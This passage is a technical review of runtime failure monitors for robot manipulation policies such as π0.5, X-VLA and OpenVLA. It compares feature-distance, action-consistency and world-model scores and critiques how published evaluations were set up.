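This starting point makes the results hard to compare across tasks. A monitor that detects nothing has a penalized detection time of 1 throughout, so its area is one minus the failure rate. That area is 0.21 for stacking the T-shaped objects, where X-VLA failed 79% of the time, and 0.71 for the drawer task, where it failed 29% of the time. An area of 0.20 would therefore be excellent for the drawer task but barely better than detecting nothing for the T-shaped objects.

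Seligmann and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, for which higher is better. It depends on the failure rate too, because a random score gets an area about equal to that rate. In the Object tasks of *LIBERO-Plus*, π0.5 failed in 12% of rollouts and X-VLA in 37%. Imagine that a monitor detects 80% of failures and raises false alarms in 10% of successes with either policy. Its precision is then

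$$\frac{0.12 \times 0.8}{0.12 \times 0.8 + 0.88 \times 0.1} \approx 0.52$$

for π0.5 and 0.82 for X-VLA. The last-layer distance had a precision-recall area of 0.43 with π0.5 and 0.90 with X-VLA on these tasks. Much of that gap could come from the failure rates, so it isn't evidence that X-VLA has better features. Two scores tested on the same rollouts of the same policy remain comparable.

### Keeping the noise fixed

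Seligmann and colleagues reuse one noise sample so that the action head's features change only with the scene. Suppose one feature varies across familiar scenes with a standard deviation of 1, and fresh noise adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 2. The recorded variance is then 1 + 4 = 5, and an unfamiliar scene that shifts the feature by 3 adds an average of 9/5 = 1.8 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. With one fixed noise sample, the variance is 1 and the same shift adds 9. Fresh noise is also drawn many times in every successful rollout, and any draw may produce a high score by accident.

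The fixed sample requires one extra pass through the action expert, which can run while the policy computes its actions. The full monitor increased the time per decision from 77 to 78 milliseconds for π0.5 and from 136 to 139 milliseconds for X-VLA. Starting the policy's real actions from the fixed sample would remove the extra pass, but the policy might then always choose the same movement where the demonstrations contain several good ones.

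Seligmann and colleagues tested how the noise affects random network distillation (RND) on π0.5. The area under the precision-recall curve averaged 0.73 across tasks with fixed noise, and 0.49 with fresh noise and features from all correction steps. π0.5 failed in 43% of rollouts on average, so 0.49 is barely better than random scoring. The area for penalized detection time also worsened, from 0.35 to 0.51, where a useless monitor would average 0.57.

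This test changed two things at once, because the noisy version also used every correction step instead of only the first. It didn't include Mahalanobis distance. Some monitors still work with fresh noise, since *SAFE* used it with π0 and got an AUROC above 70 on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks. The training data for those monitors included failed rollouts, which may have made them less sensitive to the noise.

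A fixed sample also makes the result depend on one draw. Seligmann and colleagues repeated their tests with three samples. Most results hardly changed, but for π0.5 in the toy kitchen, the 95% interval for the area under the precision-recall curve ran from 0.41 to 0.82. Averaging the scores from several fixed samples might make the monitor more dependable, but each additional sample would require an extra pass.

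### A separate distance for each action

π0.5 produced chunks of 20 actions in these tests and X-VLA chunks of 30, with 1,024 features per action. Seligmann and colleagues avoid pooling these vectors by computing a separate distance for each position in the chunk.

Suppose a feature is normally about −5 for the first action and +5 for the last, with a standard deviation of 1 at each position. If the first action's feature becomes +5, its squared distance from its own mean, divided by the variance, is 100. A monitor that pools the two positions has a mean of 0 and a variance of 26, so it gives the same value a score of only 25/26, which looks normal because +5 is typical of the last action.

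The features differ this much between positions even though the same linear layer converts all of them to movements. Seligmann and colleagues point out that the features also contain values left over from earlier layers, which the linear layer learns to discard, so these values can differ between positions without affecting the actions. They also suspect that actions further in the future need different features because those actions are harder to predict.

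The table shows the area for penalized detection time using one distance for the whole chunk and using one distance per position. The published figures for π0.5 on the cups task contradict the paper's main results, so those cells are blank.

| Task | X-VLA: no signal | X-VLA: one distance | X-VLA: per position | π0.5: no signal | π0.5: one distance | π0.5: per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
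| Blocks | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Drawer | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Cups | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.69 | – | – |
| Kitchen | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| T-shaped objects | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Mixer | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.28 |

Separate distances did better than a single distance in all 11 comparisons. With X-VLA, the single distance was close to useless for the T-shaped objects and the mixer, while the separate ones gave early warning. These results are a reason to be wary of mixing positions, although they don't directly test the pooling options in *SAFE*. Averaging the vectors first would also weaken the signal from a problem that affects a single action.

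### Other scores on the same features

Seligmann and colleagues also applied RND and logpZO, the score based on flow matching from observations to noise, to their fixed-noise features. These are the averages over the six tasks:

| Score | X-VLA: precision-recall area | X-VLA: detection-time area | π0.5: precision-recall area | π0.5: detection-time area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
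| logpZO | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Mahalanobis per position | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

The methods' averages are nearly the same, but their results on single tasks can differ a lot. For π0.5 on the blocks task, logpZO had a precision-recall area of 0.88, against 0.73 for Mahalanobis distance. For X-VLA on the T-shaped objects, logpZO had a detection-time area of 0.20, close to the 0.21 of a useless monitor, while Mahalanobis distance had 0.08. RND and logpZO were trained only once for most tasks, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They also took longer to prepare, at 153 and 183 minutes, against 70 for Mahalanobis distance.

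A score that ranks most failures above successes can still miss most failures if its threshold is too high. Seligmann and colleagues calibrated their thresholds on 20 successful rollouts, with a target of 5% false alarms. Under the usual conformal rule, the threshold is then the highest of the 20 scores, so one unusual success can push it far too high. The Mahalanobis distance detected 96% of failures with 7% false alarms for X-VLA on the drawer task, but only 3% of failures for π0.5 on the blocks task. Its precision-recall area in the second case was 0.73, well above the failure rate of 0.44, which is roughly what a random score would get.

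### Comparing features with actions

The other half of the monitor checks whether the policy keeps to its plan, without using the features. On most tasks, π0.5 predicts 20 actions, carries out ten and then predicts 20 more, so the old and new plans overlap for ten actions. The action-consistency score is the average difference between the two planned gripper positions, divided by how far the new plan moves the gripper during the overlap. A disagreement of 1 cm counts as 0.1 if the gripper is due to move 10 cm, and as 0.5 if it is due to move 2 cm. The score also retains 90% of its previous value at each decision, so that one sensible change of plan doesn't set off an alarm.

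Here are the precision-recall areas for both scores:

| Task | X-VLA: failure rate | X-VLA: consistency | X-VLA: feature distance | π0.5: failure rate | π0.5: consistency | π0.5: feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Drawer | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Cups | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Kitchen | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
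| T-shaped objects | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mixer | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The consistency score did better in seven of the 12 cases and the feature distance in three. Seligmann and colleagues tuned the consistency score on the cups task, so its results there may slightly overstate its performance. On *LIBERO-Plus*, consistency also had a higher average area than the feature distance for both policies (0.96 against 0.87 for X-VLA, and 0.75 against 0.64 for π0.5).

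The two scores miss different failures. Consistency works well when a failing robot makes quick, jerky movements, as it often did in the blocks and kitchen tasks. It can miss a robot that smoothly repeats the same failed attempt or falls back on a default movement that doesn't fit the scene. The feature distance tends to detect more of those failures, but it can miss a robot that keeps changing its plan while its features stay close to the training data. If the features look normal and the plan stays steady, both scores can miss the failure or detect it late.

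The feature distance often detects failures sooner than the consistency score because it needs no smoothing. For X-VLA in the kitchen, both scores separated failures from successes perfectly, but the detection-time area was 0.20 for the distance and 0.25 for consistency.

Raising an alarm when either score passes its threshold detects more kinds of failure, but it adds the weaker score's false alarms. For π0.5 on the cups task, the combination had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.63, better than either score alone. In the kitchen, it had 0.74, far below the 0.99 for consistency alone.

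A monitor without access to the policy's features or the camera images can sometimes do as well as the last-layer distance. Seligmann and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to predict the arm's next pose from its earlier poses and commands, and used the prediction error as a failure score. The area under its precision-recall curve was 0.72 for π0.5 on the drawer task, against 0.69 for the last-layer distance, but only 0.52 for X-VLA in the kitchen, against 1.00.

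### The size of each effect

With the layer fixed, removing fresh noise and the later correction steps gave the largest improvement in the tests with π0.5, lowering the detection-time area by 0.16. Keeping the action positions separate lowered it by 0.11 on average for π0.5 and 0.12 for X-VLA. Switching between RND, logpZO and Mahalanobis distance changed the average by no more than 0.02. When a monitor has demonstrations of the task, how the features are prepared seems to matter much more than which of these three scores it uses.

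The type of score matters more on new tasks. For OpenVLA on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, *SAFE* reports an AUROC of 46.9 for RND, 55.2 for Euclidean nearest-neighbour distance, 69.5 for the cosine version and 73.5 for the MLP probe. All four used the last layer, though their pooling could differ. Changing from Euclidean to cosine distance raised AUROC by 14 points without new features or training data. On unseen π0-FAST tasks, the same change raised it by only half a point, so a designer would have to test the scores again for each policy.

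## Policy encoders compared with generic image encoders

Most monitors so far use the policy's internal vectors. A fair comparison with a public image network, such as CLIP or DINOv2, would compute the same score on both kinds of features from the same rollouts. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) came close to this comparison on a simulated task.

### Closing a box with three encoders

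In this task, two mobile robot arms have 24 seconds to close the three lids of a box. The policy is a small diffusion model trained on 50 demonstrations. Its encoder takes a point cloud, a set of 3D points on the surfaces of objects. Agia and colleagues compared this encoder with CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and with ResNet18, a pretrained image classifier. CLIP and ResNet18 received camera images and were not trained on the task.

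The scoring method was the same for all three. At each decision, the monitor computed the Mahalanobis distance to vectors from 50 successful rollouts and added it to a running total. It raised an alarm when the total passed the 95th percentile of the totals from those rollouts.

The policy succeeded in 91% of rollouts with familiar box sizes and 41% of rollouts with sizes outside the demonstrations. The table also includes two scores based on the policy's actions. The denoising error measures how well the policy removes noise that the monitor has added to its planned actions. STAC compares batches of actions planned at consecutive decisions, over the period where the plans overlap.

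| Score | Familiar sizes: failures detected | Familiar sizes: false alarms | New sizes: failures detected | New sizes: false alarms | New sizes: average time of alarm in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, policy encoder | 25% | 2% | 100% | 100% | 1.6 s |
| Distance, CLIP | 100% | 5% | 100% | 100% | 8.2 s |
| Distance, ResNet18 | 100% | 5% | 100% | 100% | 15.5 s |
| Denoising error | 100% | 10% | 100% | 6% | 14.5 s |
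| STAC | 100% | 6% | 99% | 7% | 14.7 s |

With new box sizes, the distance scores raised an alarm in every rollout, whichever encoder they used, so they could not distinguish failures from successes. The two action-based scores detected almost all the failures with few false alarms. Changing the kind of score therefore helped far more than changing the encoder.

The policy encoder did little more than detect a new box size. Over both sets of boxes, it detected 94% of failures with 30% false alarms. If half of the rollouts had a box of an unfamiliar size, a monitor that flagged exactly those rollouts would have similar results. In every 200 rollouts, it would flag 59 of the 68 failures (87%) and 41 of the 132 successes (31%).

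The generic encoders seem to do better on familiar boxes, but this may partly reflect elapsed time. A running total tends to be higher for longer rollouts, and in the paper's setup a rollout can end as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed rollouts may score higher partly because they last longer. The alarms in these failures came late, after 15.7 seconds on average for CLIP and 17.9 for ResNet18.

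A running total of distances is more likely to reflect mainly the number of decisions when the vectors are large. ResNet18's final vector has 512 numbers. If these were independent and normally distributed, the distance at an ordinary decision would be about 22.6, give or take 0.7, and the running total would be nearly proportional to the number of decisions. The baselines should therefore have included a monitor that only counts decisions. The policy also failed in only 9% of rollouts with familiar boxes, so the difference between 25% and 100% may depend on very few failures.

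### Why the policy encoder reacted first

With new box sizes, the policy encoder's alarm came after 1.6 seconds. If successful rollouts last about 20 seconds, the running total of distances can pass the threshold that early only if each distance is about 12 times its usual size. The same estimate gives 2.4 times for CLIP and 1.3 times for ResNet18. The policy encoder, which was trained on the task, therefore reacted most strongly to the new boxes relative to its usual variation, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the claim about generic features.

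This is consistent with the invariance argument, which covers only changes that don't affect the correct action. The arms have to move differently for a larger box, so the policy needs information about its size. Agia and colleagues also chose point clouds because they make size and position easier to detect, noting that a 5% increase in size may hardly show in an image. The early alarm may therefore be due to the point cloud rather than to training on the task.

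The best distance score worked well on PushT, a task in which the robot pushes a flat T-shaped object to a target position, because unfamiliar object shapes happened to coincide with failure. In that situation, novelty alone would be a good predictor of failure. In the imagined set of 200 rollouts, if the policy had failed with 95 of the 100 unfamiliar boxes, the monitor that only recognized box size would have had a false-alarm rate of 5% instead of 31%.

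Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, later included this study as a chapter of a doctoral thesis.

### Familiar and unfamiliar roads

A driving experiment shows how strongly a generic encoder can react to a new setting. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) used images from CARLA, a driving simulator. The monitor had to detect scenes that can fool a self-driving car, such as a billboard showing a stop sign or a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights. The labels marked unusual scenes, not failures of a driving policy, although every unusual scene in this test called for the car to intervene.

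CLIP encoded the camera image, and two language models, MPNet and Mistral, encoded a list of the objects in view. For all three, the score was the average distance to the five closest vectors from ordinary driving, with the threshold at the 95th percentile. The results used for comparison came from an earlier study that computed Mahalanobis distance on features from the car's own object detector.

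| Features | Score | Unusual scenes detected | False alarms | False alarms on new routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car's object detector | Mahalanobis | 40% | 13% | – |
| CLIP, from the image | Five nearest | 86% | 5% | 57% |
| MPNet, from the object list | Five nearest | 69% | 5% | – |
| Mistral, from the object list | Five nearest | 95% | 5% | 19% |

The generic encoder did far better than the one trained for the car, but the features may not explain the whole difference because the two encoders were also paired with different scores. In addition, an object detector trained to find stop signs may reasonably produce similar features for a real sign and a picture of one.

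For the last column, Sinha and colleagues removed the ordinary images of every route where an unusual scene occurred. The monitor then had no record of the roads the car was driving on, and its false alarm rate with CLIP rose from 5% to 57%. They attribute the rise to CLIP's mixture of visual detail and meaning, which makes a different street look new even when nothing on it matters to the driver.

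This is good evidence that generic image features react to harmless changes, but it doesn't show that task-trained features react less, because the car's object detector did not go through the same test.

The object list leaves out lighting and texture, so a language model that reads it should be much less sensitive to how a street looks. But Mistral's false alarms almost quadrupled on new routes, and MPNet's balanced accuracy fell from 82% to 72%, so Sinha and colleagues go too far in describing the approach as unaffected by visual appearance. They also corrected the object lists by hand or from the simulator's own data to remove detection errors. Mistral's accuracy was 94% with the corrected lists but only 70% with the uncorrected ones.

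These rates are per image, so a car that processes several images a second could have frequent false alarms even at 5%.

### Observations and planned actions as inputs

The distance scores compared so far use only the scene. Xu and colleagues tested nine scores, some of which also use the actions the policy is about to take. The observation vector combines the image features and the robot's state from the two most recent steps.

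| Input | Scores |
|---|---|
| Observation vector | logpZO, PCA-kmeans and three others |
| Observation vector and planned actions | RND and one other |
| Planned actions | STAC and SPARC, a measure of how smooth the movement is |

Some scores can take only one kind of input. For the others, Xu and colleagues kept the combination of inputs that worked best but give no results for the ones they rejected, so we can't tell how much worse RND would perform without the planned actions, or logpZO without the robot's state.

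The rankings give some indirect evidence. The simulation tests covered four tasks, each with and without a camera shift, and used two measures of accuracy, making 16 comparisons. logpZO ranked in the top three in 11 of them, RND in 10, STAC in 9 and PCA-kmeans in 3. logpZO and PCA-kmeans use the same vector, so the gap between them comes entirely from how they turn it into a score. RND also uses the planned actions but had no clear advantage over logpZO, although the two methods differ in other ways too.

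Xu and colleagues report an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These averages use the best-performing score in each setting, so a designer, who has to choose one score in advance, should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

They also noticed that the learned scores sometimes depend more on simple robot state, such as whether the gripper is open, than on visual features. In those cases, replacing the image encoder might change little. Seligmann and colleagues' recurrent network, which used only the arm's poses and commands, did about as well as last-layer features on one task. A monitor that uses only robot state would therefore be a useful baseline when comparing encoders.

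All the observation vectors came from encoders trained together with the policy. For a spill-wiping task, the encoder was a CLIP model fine-tuned on the robot's demonstrations. Those demonstrations had only white and grey towels, and the test introduced a green one. In a second real task, the robot had to fold a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar spatula beside it. With thresholds set only on familiar scenes, most scores performed worse on these tests, and some raised false alarms in nearly every successful rollout.

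Training the encoder on the task therefore didn't reliably prevent false alarms in new scenes. Many of the successful rollouts were slower or jerkier than usual, so the false alarms don't prove that the features overreacted to colour or to the spatula. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these rollouts should perhaps count as failures.

### World models as a feature source

An image encoder can't represent what the robot is about to do. A gripper above a cup looks the same whether the policy is about to close it gently on the cup or knock the cup over. A world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change, can take the planned movement as input and still be separate from the policy.

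*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds a failure monitor on V-JEPA 2-AC, a version of V-JEPA 2 that also takes actions as input. Its frozen visual encoder converts the eight most recent frames into patch vectors. A second network, trained on the robot's rollouts, predicts the patch vectors that will result from the planned actions. The monitor averages each frame's 256 predicted patch vectors into one vector of 1,408 numbers. A small network, trained on successful and failed rollouts, then turns the sequence of these vectors into a failure score.

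The paper's main comparison is between complete methods, but one pair comes fairly close to comparing features, because both methods use an LSTM. The pair is the *SAFE* probe, which uses vectors from inside the policy, and one version of the new monitor. The table gives AUROC. LIBERO-Long is another name for LIBERO-10.

| Test | Policy | Policy features, LSTM | World-model features, LSTM | World-model features, transformer |
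|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | π0-FAST | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| ManiSkill-Long | π0-FAST | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | π0.5 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Real ReactorX arm | ACT | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Real ReactorX arm | π0.5 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Real ReactorX arm | SmolVLA | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Real Franka arm | GR00T N1.5 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.89 |

When both sets of features were fed to an LSTM, the world-model features did better in four tests and the policy features in three. With a transformer, the new monitor outperformed the *SAFE* probe in six of the seven tests, but Zhang and colleagues didn't try a transformer on the policy features. Much of the published advantage could therefore come from the detector rather than the features.

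The policy-based probes may also have been poorly tuned. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the MLP version of the *SAFE* probe had an AUROC of 0.52 on LIBERO-Long, barely above chance. *SAFE* reported 0.80 for the same kind of probe with the same policy, on tasks the probe had not been trained on. Zhang and colleagues split the rollouts at random, so their test tasks also appeared in training, which should have made detection easier. On the real arm, an AUROC of 0.43 with SmolVLA, which is below chance, also suggests that something went wrong in training.

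Task difficulty and elapsed time could raise the results for both types of encoder. Li and colleagues' task-only score of 0.84 for π0-FAST is not far below the 0.86 to 0.91 here. The transformer also receives each vector's position in the sequence, so it has direct access to the number of steps so far.

*ContactGuard* (2026) tests more directly whether predicting the future helps. Its monitor starts a few steps before the gripper closes, and a frozen world model predicts the result of the planned actions. On real tasks that involve contact with objects, the predicted vectors gave better warning of failure than the current ones. The score also changed when the researchers altered the proposed action but kept the scene the same, which a score based only on the current image could not do.

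A world model can also produce a failure score without any failed rollouts. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, trained one on images compressed by NVIDIA's pretrained Cosmos Tokenizer and used the model's uncertainty about its predictions as the score. Its detection rate was 3.8% higher than the next-best learned method's, and it had about a twentieth as many trainable parameters. This result also compares whole monitors, so it provides little evidence about whether Cosmos features are better than another encoder's.

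### Training objective, inputs and vector size

If a failure monitor that uses CLIP's features outperforms one that uses the policy encoder's features, CLIP's training on captions may have produced more useful features. The two encoders may also have received different inputs or produced vectors of different sizes. Published comparisons rarely separate these explanations.

| Comparison | Training objective | Inputs | Vector size | Score |
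|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy encoder and CLIP, Agia and colleagues | Different | Different | Not matched | Same |
| CLIP and ResNet18, Agia and colleagues | Different | Same | Similar | Same |
| Car's object detector and CLIP, Sinha and colleagues | Different | Same | Not matched | Different |
| Policy and world-model features, Zhang and colleagues | Different | Different | Not matched | Both LSTMs |

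The cleanest of these four comparisons is between two generic encoders, CLIP and ResNet18. Their detection and false-alarm rates were identical, but CLIP's alarms came much earlier with new box sizes. None of the four compares a generic encoder with a task-trained one that differs only in its training objective.

Differences in input are the easiest to remove, because a monitor with an external encoder can usually also obtain the joint state and the instruction and combine them with the image features. Agia and colleagues added gripper positions to the policy encoder's vector and found that performance stayed about the same. The result might be different on a task where the arm blocks the camera's view.

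Vector size affects failure detection even when two encoders carry the same information about failure. Suppose a failure shifts one feature by five times its usual standard deviation, which adds 25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. With 128 independent, normally distributed features, the squared distance has a standard deviation of 16, so the failure raises it by about 1.6 standard deviations. With 512 such features, the standard deviation is 32, and the same failure raises the squared distance by only about 0.8 standard deviations.

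A larger vector also needs more data. The 50 successful rollouts in the box task contain at most about 1,500 decisions, and consecutive decisions look alike, so there is very little data for estimating a 512 by 512 covariance matrix. Reducing both encoders' vectors to, say, 64 numbers with principal components would make the comparison fairer, although it could discard a rare feature that matters. Reporting results at several sizes would show whether this happens.

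Comparing OpenVLA's retrained copy of DINOv2 with the public original would be the easiest way to isolate the effect of task training. Both encoders accept the same image and return vectors of the same size for the same patches, so running them on the same rollouts, with the same pooling and score, would leave training as the only difference. The CLIP encoder in the spill-wiping task would allow a similar test, but Xu and colleagues didn't compare it with the original CLIP.

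Even this test would cover only one generic encoder, so a result for DINOv2 might not apply to V-JEPA 2, which is less sensitive to lighting.

### The case for an external encoder

An external encoder can work when the policy's internals can't be accessed. A company may offer a policy as an online service that returns only actions, or in a form whose layers are hard to record. The monitor in *Foresight* needs only the camera images and the planned actions.

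Policy updates are another reason to use an external encoder. Fine-tuning changes a policy's internal vectors, so the stored examples and probes from the old version may no longer be usable, while an external encoder returns the same vector for the same image. The operator would still have to check the threshold, because the updated policy may move differently and take the robot into situations that the old calibration rollouts didn't include.

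A monitor that can in principle work with several policies may not transfer between them. Zhang and colleagues trained their detector on rollouts of one policy and tested it on rollouts of another. On rollouts of ACT, a small imitation-learning policy, a detector trained on π0.5 reached an AUROC of 0.94, about the same as one trained on ACT itself. On rollouts of π0.5, a detector trained on ACT reached only 0.56, compared with 0.87 for one trained on π0.5. They suggest that π0.5 often recovers from mistakes that would end an attempt by ACT. For example, if it misses the first toy, it may pick up the second and then return for the first. A detector trained only on ACT could classify the first miss as a failure.

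Transfer from π0-FAST to OpenVLA on LIBERO-Long gave an AUROC of 0.64 but a balanced accuracy of 0.90, which is odd because that accuracy with a constant alarm threshold would imply an AUROC of at least 0.80. Both figures can be right because the threshold varied over time, while the AUROC used only each rollout's highest score. But then the threshold's variation over time must have contributed a lot to the accuracy, and elapsed time may be part of the reason.

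An external encoder may also capture differences that the policy's encoder misses, such as that between a paper cup and a ceramic mug. The box experiment is consistent with this, since on familiar boxes CLIP and ResNet18 detected failures that the policy encoder missed. However, the two kinds of encoder aren't fully independent. OpenVLA's visual encoder started from DINOv2 and SigLIP, so it may share some of their weaknesses. No encoder can detect an object hidden from the camera.

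The main drawback of image features is that they contain no information about whether the policy can handle the scene. Agia and colleagues make this criticism of all three of their distance scores, including the one that uses the policy's own encoder. A policy's encoder processes the scene before the policy chooses an action, so using it doesn't by itself solve the problem. A monitor needs the planned actions, labelled failures or other evidence of how the policy performs.

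Running a second network also takes time. On a small onboard computer, the system by Sinha and colleagues took 25 milliseconds to detect the objects in an image and 28 more to process the list of objects with MPNet. Mistral took 320 milliseconds. The last-layer monitor by Seligmann and colleagues added only 1 to 3 milliseconds per decision, though on different hardware. Zhang and colleagues list the computation and delay of their world model as a major limitation, especially for robots that have to react quickly.

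## Tests that change the image but not the task

If generic image features react to visual details that don't matter to the task, a monitor that uses them should raise more alarms when the lighting changes but the robot still succeeds. Ordinary rollouts can't show this clearly because the scene, the robot's movements and the outcome tend to change together. It is more direct to change the scene deliberately and count alarms separately for successes and failures.

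### Four kinds of rollout

Such a test produces four kinds of rollout. The table gives invented alarm rates for a monitor that mostly detects novelty and one that mostly detects failure.

| Rollout | Novelty monitor | Failure monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged scene, success | 5% | 5% |
| Changed scene, success | 90% | 10% |
| Unchanged scene, failure | 20% | 80% |
| Changed scene, failure | 95% | 85% |

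Combining results from both scenes can hide the difference between these monitors. Suppose the test has 90 successes and 10 failures in the unchanged scene, and 10 successes and 90 failures in the changed one. The novelty monitor then detects 87.5% of failures with 13.5% false alarms, compared with 84.5% and 5.5% for the failure monitor. The novelty monitor does this well only because 90% of the runs in the changed scene fail.

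Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, divide their rollouts into these four groups. They point out that the important comparison is between successes in changed scenes and failures in unchanged ones, because a pure novelty detector gives the successes higher failure scores. *EqC* (2026), a paper on robots that keep learning after deployment, likewise labels rollouts only by their outcome, so an alarm during an unfamiliar but successful attempt counts as an error.

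A change that leaves the task the same may still make the policy fail, so whether the change is benign also depends on the outcome. Rajaprakash and colleagues added objects that the instruction didn't mention and that didn't block the robot's path, and they reworded instructions without changing their meaning. In the data they used to train a monitor for OpenVLA, 112 of 256 rollouts with these changes failed, compared with 81 of 450 without them.

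### Three changes to OpenVLA's camera image

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren changed the images OpenVLA receives but kept the simulated objects, the instruction and the rule for success the same. Occlusion covered part of the image with a black rectangle. Camera jitter moved the image sideways or up and down and filled the exposed edge with black, and colour shift rescaled the red, green and blue channels. They ran 20 rollouts of each of five LIBERO-10 tasks under each condition. OpenVLA succeeded in 57 of 100 rollouts with the original images and 17 of 100 with occlusion.

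A linear probe was trained on occluded rollouts to recognize the steps just before a failure. Software logged a failure when the robot grasped the wrong object, dropped something or stopped getting closer to its target. If none of these happened, it logged the failure at the time limit. Nobody checked the logged times by hand. The test measured whether the probe scored the last 15 steps before a logged failure higher than other steps from failed rollouts.

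The AUROC was 0.952 at layer 8, 0.801 at layer 10 and 0.972 at layer 16. A score that measured how much OpenVLA's actions varied when the image moved slightly had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than chance.

The probe couldn't get these results by detecting the rectangle alone, because every step in the comparison had one. But it could have learned to recognize late steps. If every failure was logged at the end of its rollout, a score that only counted steps would rank all the positive steps above all the others and reach an AUROC of 1. Mahato and Ren report an advance warning of 444 steps in one set of occluded runs. The failures in those runs must therefore have been logged at step 444 or later on average, which is close to the 520-step limit.

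### Why the results may not carry over to new rollouts

The test rollouts reused the tasks, starting positions and random seed of the training rollouts. The rectangle depended only on the seed, the task, the rollout's number and the time step, so a test rollout could be almost a copy of one from training. The probe received about 11,000 numbers per step and had roughly 1,700 positive steps to learn from, so it could have memorized much of what it needed. Splitting the data by rollout wouldn't solve this, because the near-copies would still be on both sides of the split.

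In another set of runs, the robot received a dummy action whenever a warning was active, which took it off its original path. These runs give some idea of what happens when the rollouts are no longer copies.

| Layer | AUROC, normal occluded runs | AUROC, occluded runs with dummy actions | Warnings per rollout, original images | Warnings per rollout, occluded images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.952 | 0.811 | 3.97 | 6.51 |
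| 10 | 0.801 | 0.557 | 4.32 | 3.28 |
| 16 | 0.972 | 0.815 | 3.32 | 10.02 |

The AUROC fell by about 0.14 to 0.24, as we would expect if the probe had partly memorized the original rollouts. However, the dummy actions may also have made failures look different.

Layer 10 did worst in both sets of runs. It also did worst with a simpler score, which measured how far the features had moved along the average difference between failed and successful rollouts (0.666, 0.585 and 0.654 for the three layers). Layer 10 may still contain as much information about failure as the other layers, because each layer had its own rollouts and those recorded for layer 10 may have been harder to classify.

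The layer-16 probe had an AUROC of 0.689 on failed rollouts when applied to jittered images without retraining, so it had learned something more general than the appearance of a black rectangle. Mahato and Ren suggest that it may respond to poor image quality or to progress through the task. Image quality could explain the result only if it varied during a rollout, because all the steps in this comparison came from jittered images. Task progress seems more likely, because the tasks and starting positions were the same. A probe that had learned what the late stages of those five tasks look like would probably still recognize them in a slightly shifted image.

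### Alarms under occlusion and colour shift

The warning counts are more relevant to benign changes. With original images, the linear probes averaged at least 3.32 warnings per rollout. The threshold was set using the same rollouts, so new rollouts could produce more warnings.

Occlusion tripled the number of warnings at layer 16 but reduced it at layer 10, which suggests that layers can respond very differently to the same visual change. Occluded rollouts last longer because more of them fail, but this probably doesn't explain the whole increase at layer 16. If 43% of the rollouts with original images ran to the limit of 520 steps, the average length was at least 224 steps, so the occluded rollouts could be at most 2.3 times as long on average. Mahato and Ren don't count warnings separately for the rollouts that succeeded under occlusion, so the extra warnings at layer 16 may be correct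 detections or false alarms.

The colour shift should have settled this, because all 100 rollouts succeeded. If the colours made no difference and OpenVLA's true success rate were 57%, the probability of 100 successes in a row would be about $4 \times 10^{-25}$. Changing the colours is also unlikely to have fixed all 43 failures, especially as the starting positions were the same. An error in recording the outcomes seems more likely. The paper notes that the AUROC is undefined without failures but doesn't explain why there were none.

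The paper also does not report how many warnings occurred in the colour-shifted rollouts. If the successes are real, these rollouts are what a test of benign changes needs, and counting the warnings would require only the stored features.

An easier test could avoid the problem of changed behaviour. A researcher could take the images from a successful rollout, shift their colours and pass both versions through the network. The robot's position and the stage of the task would be identical in each pair, so any difference in the failure score would come from the colours. If OpenVLA also chose the same actions for both versions, the colour change would be harmless at that step. The researcher could repeat the test on every layer of OpenVLA and on the public version of DINOv2, using the same images.

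### Novelty combined with uncertain actions

Römer and colleagues assume that a failure usually involves both an unfamiliar observation and uncertainty about what to do. Their detector, FIPER, scores each and raises an alarm only when both scores are above their thresholds. It monitors small policies that do a single task.

FIPER's novelty score applies random network distillation to the policy's own observation features, which come from a ResNet-18 trained together with the policy. The score sums the distillation error over recent decisions.

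For the uncertainty score, the policy generates between 30 and 256 alternative action chunks from the same observation. FIPER divides space into cells and, for each future step, calculates the entropy of the planned gripper positions,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of chunks that put the gripper in cell $c$. It then adds up the entropies of all the steps in the chunk.

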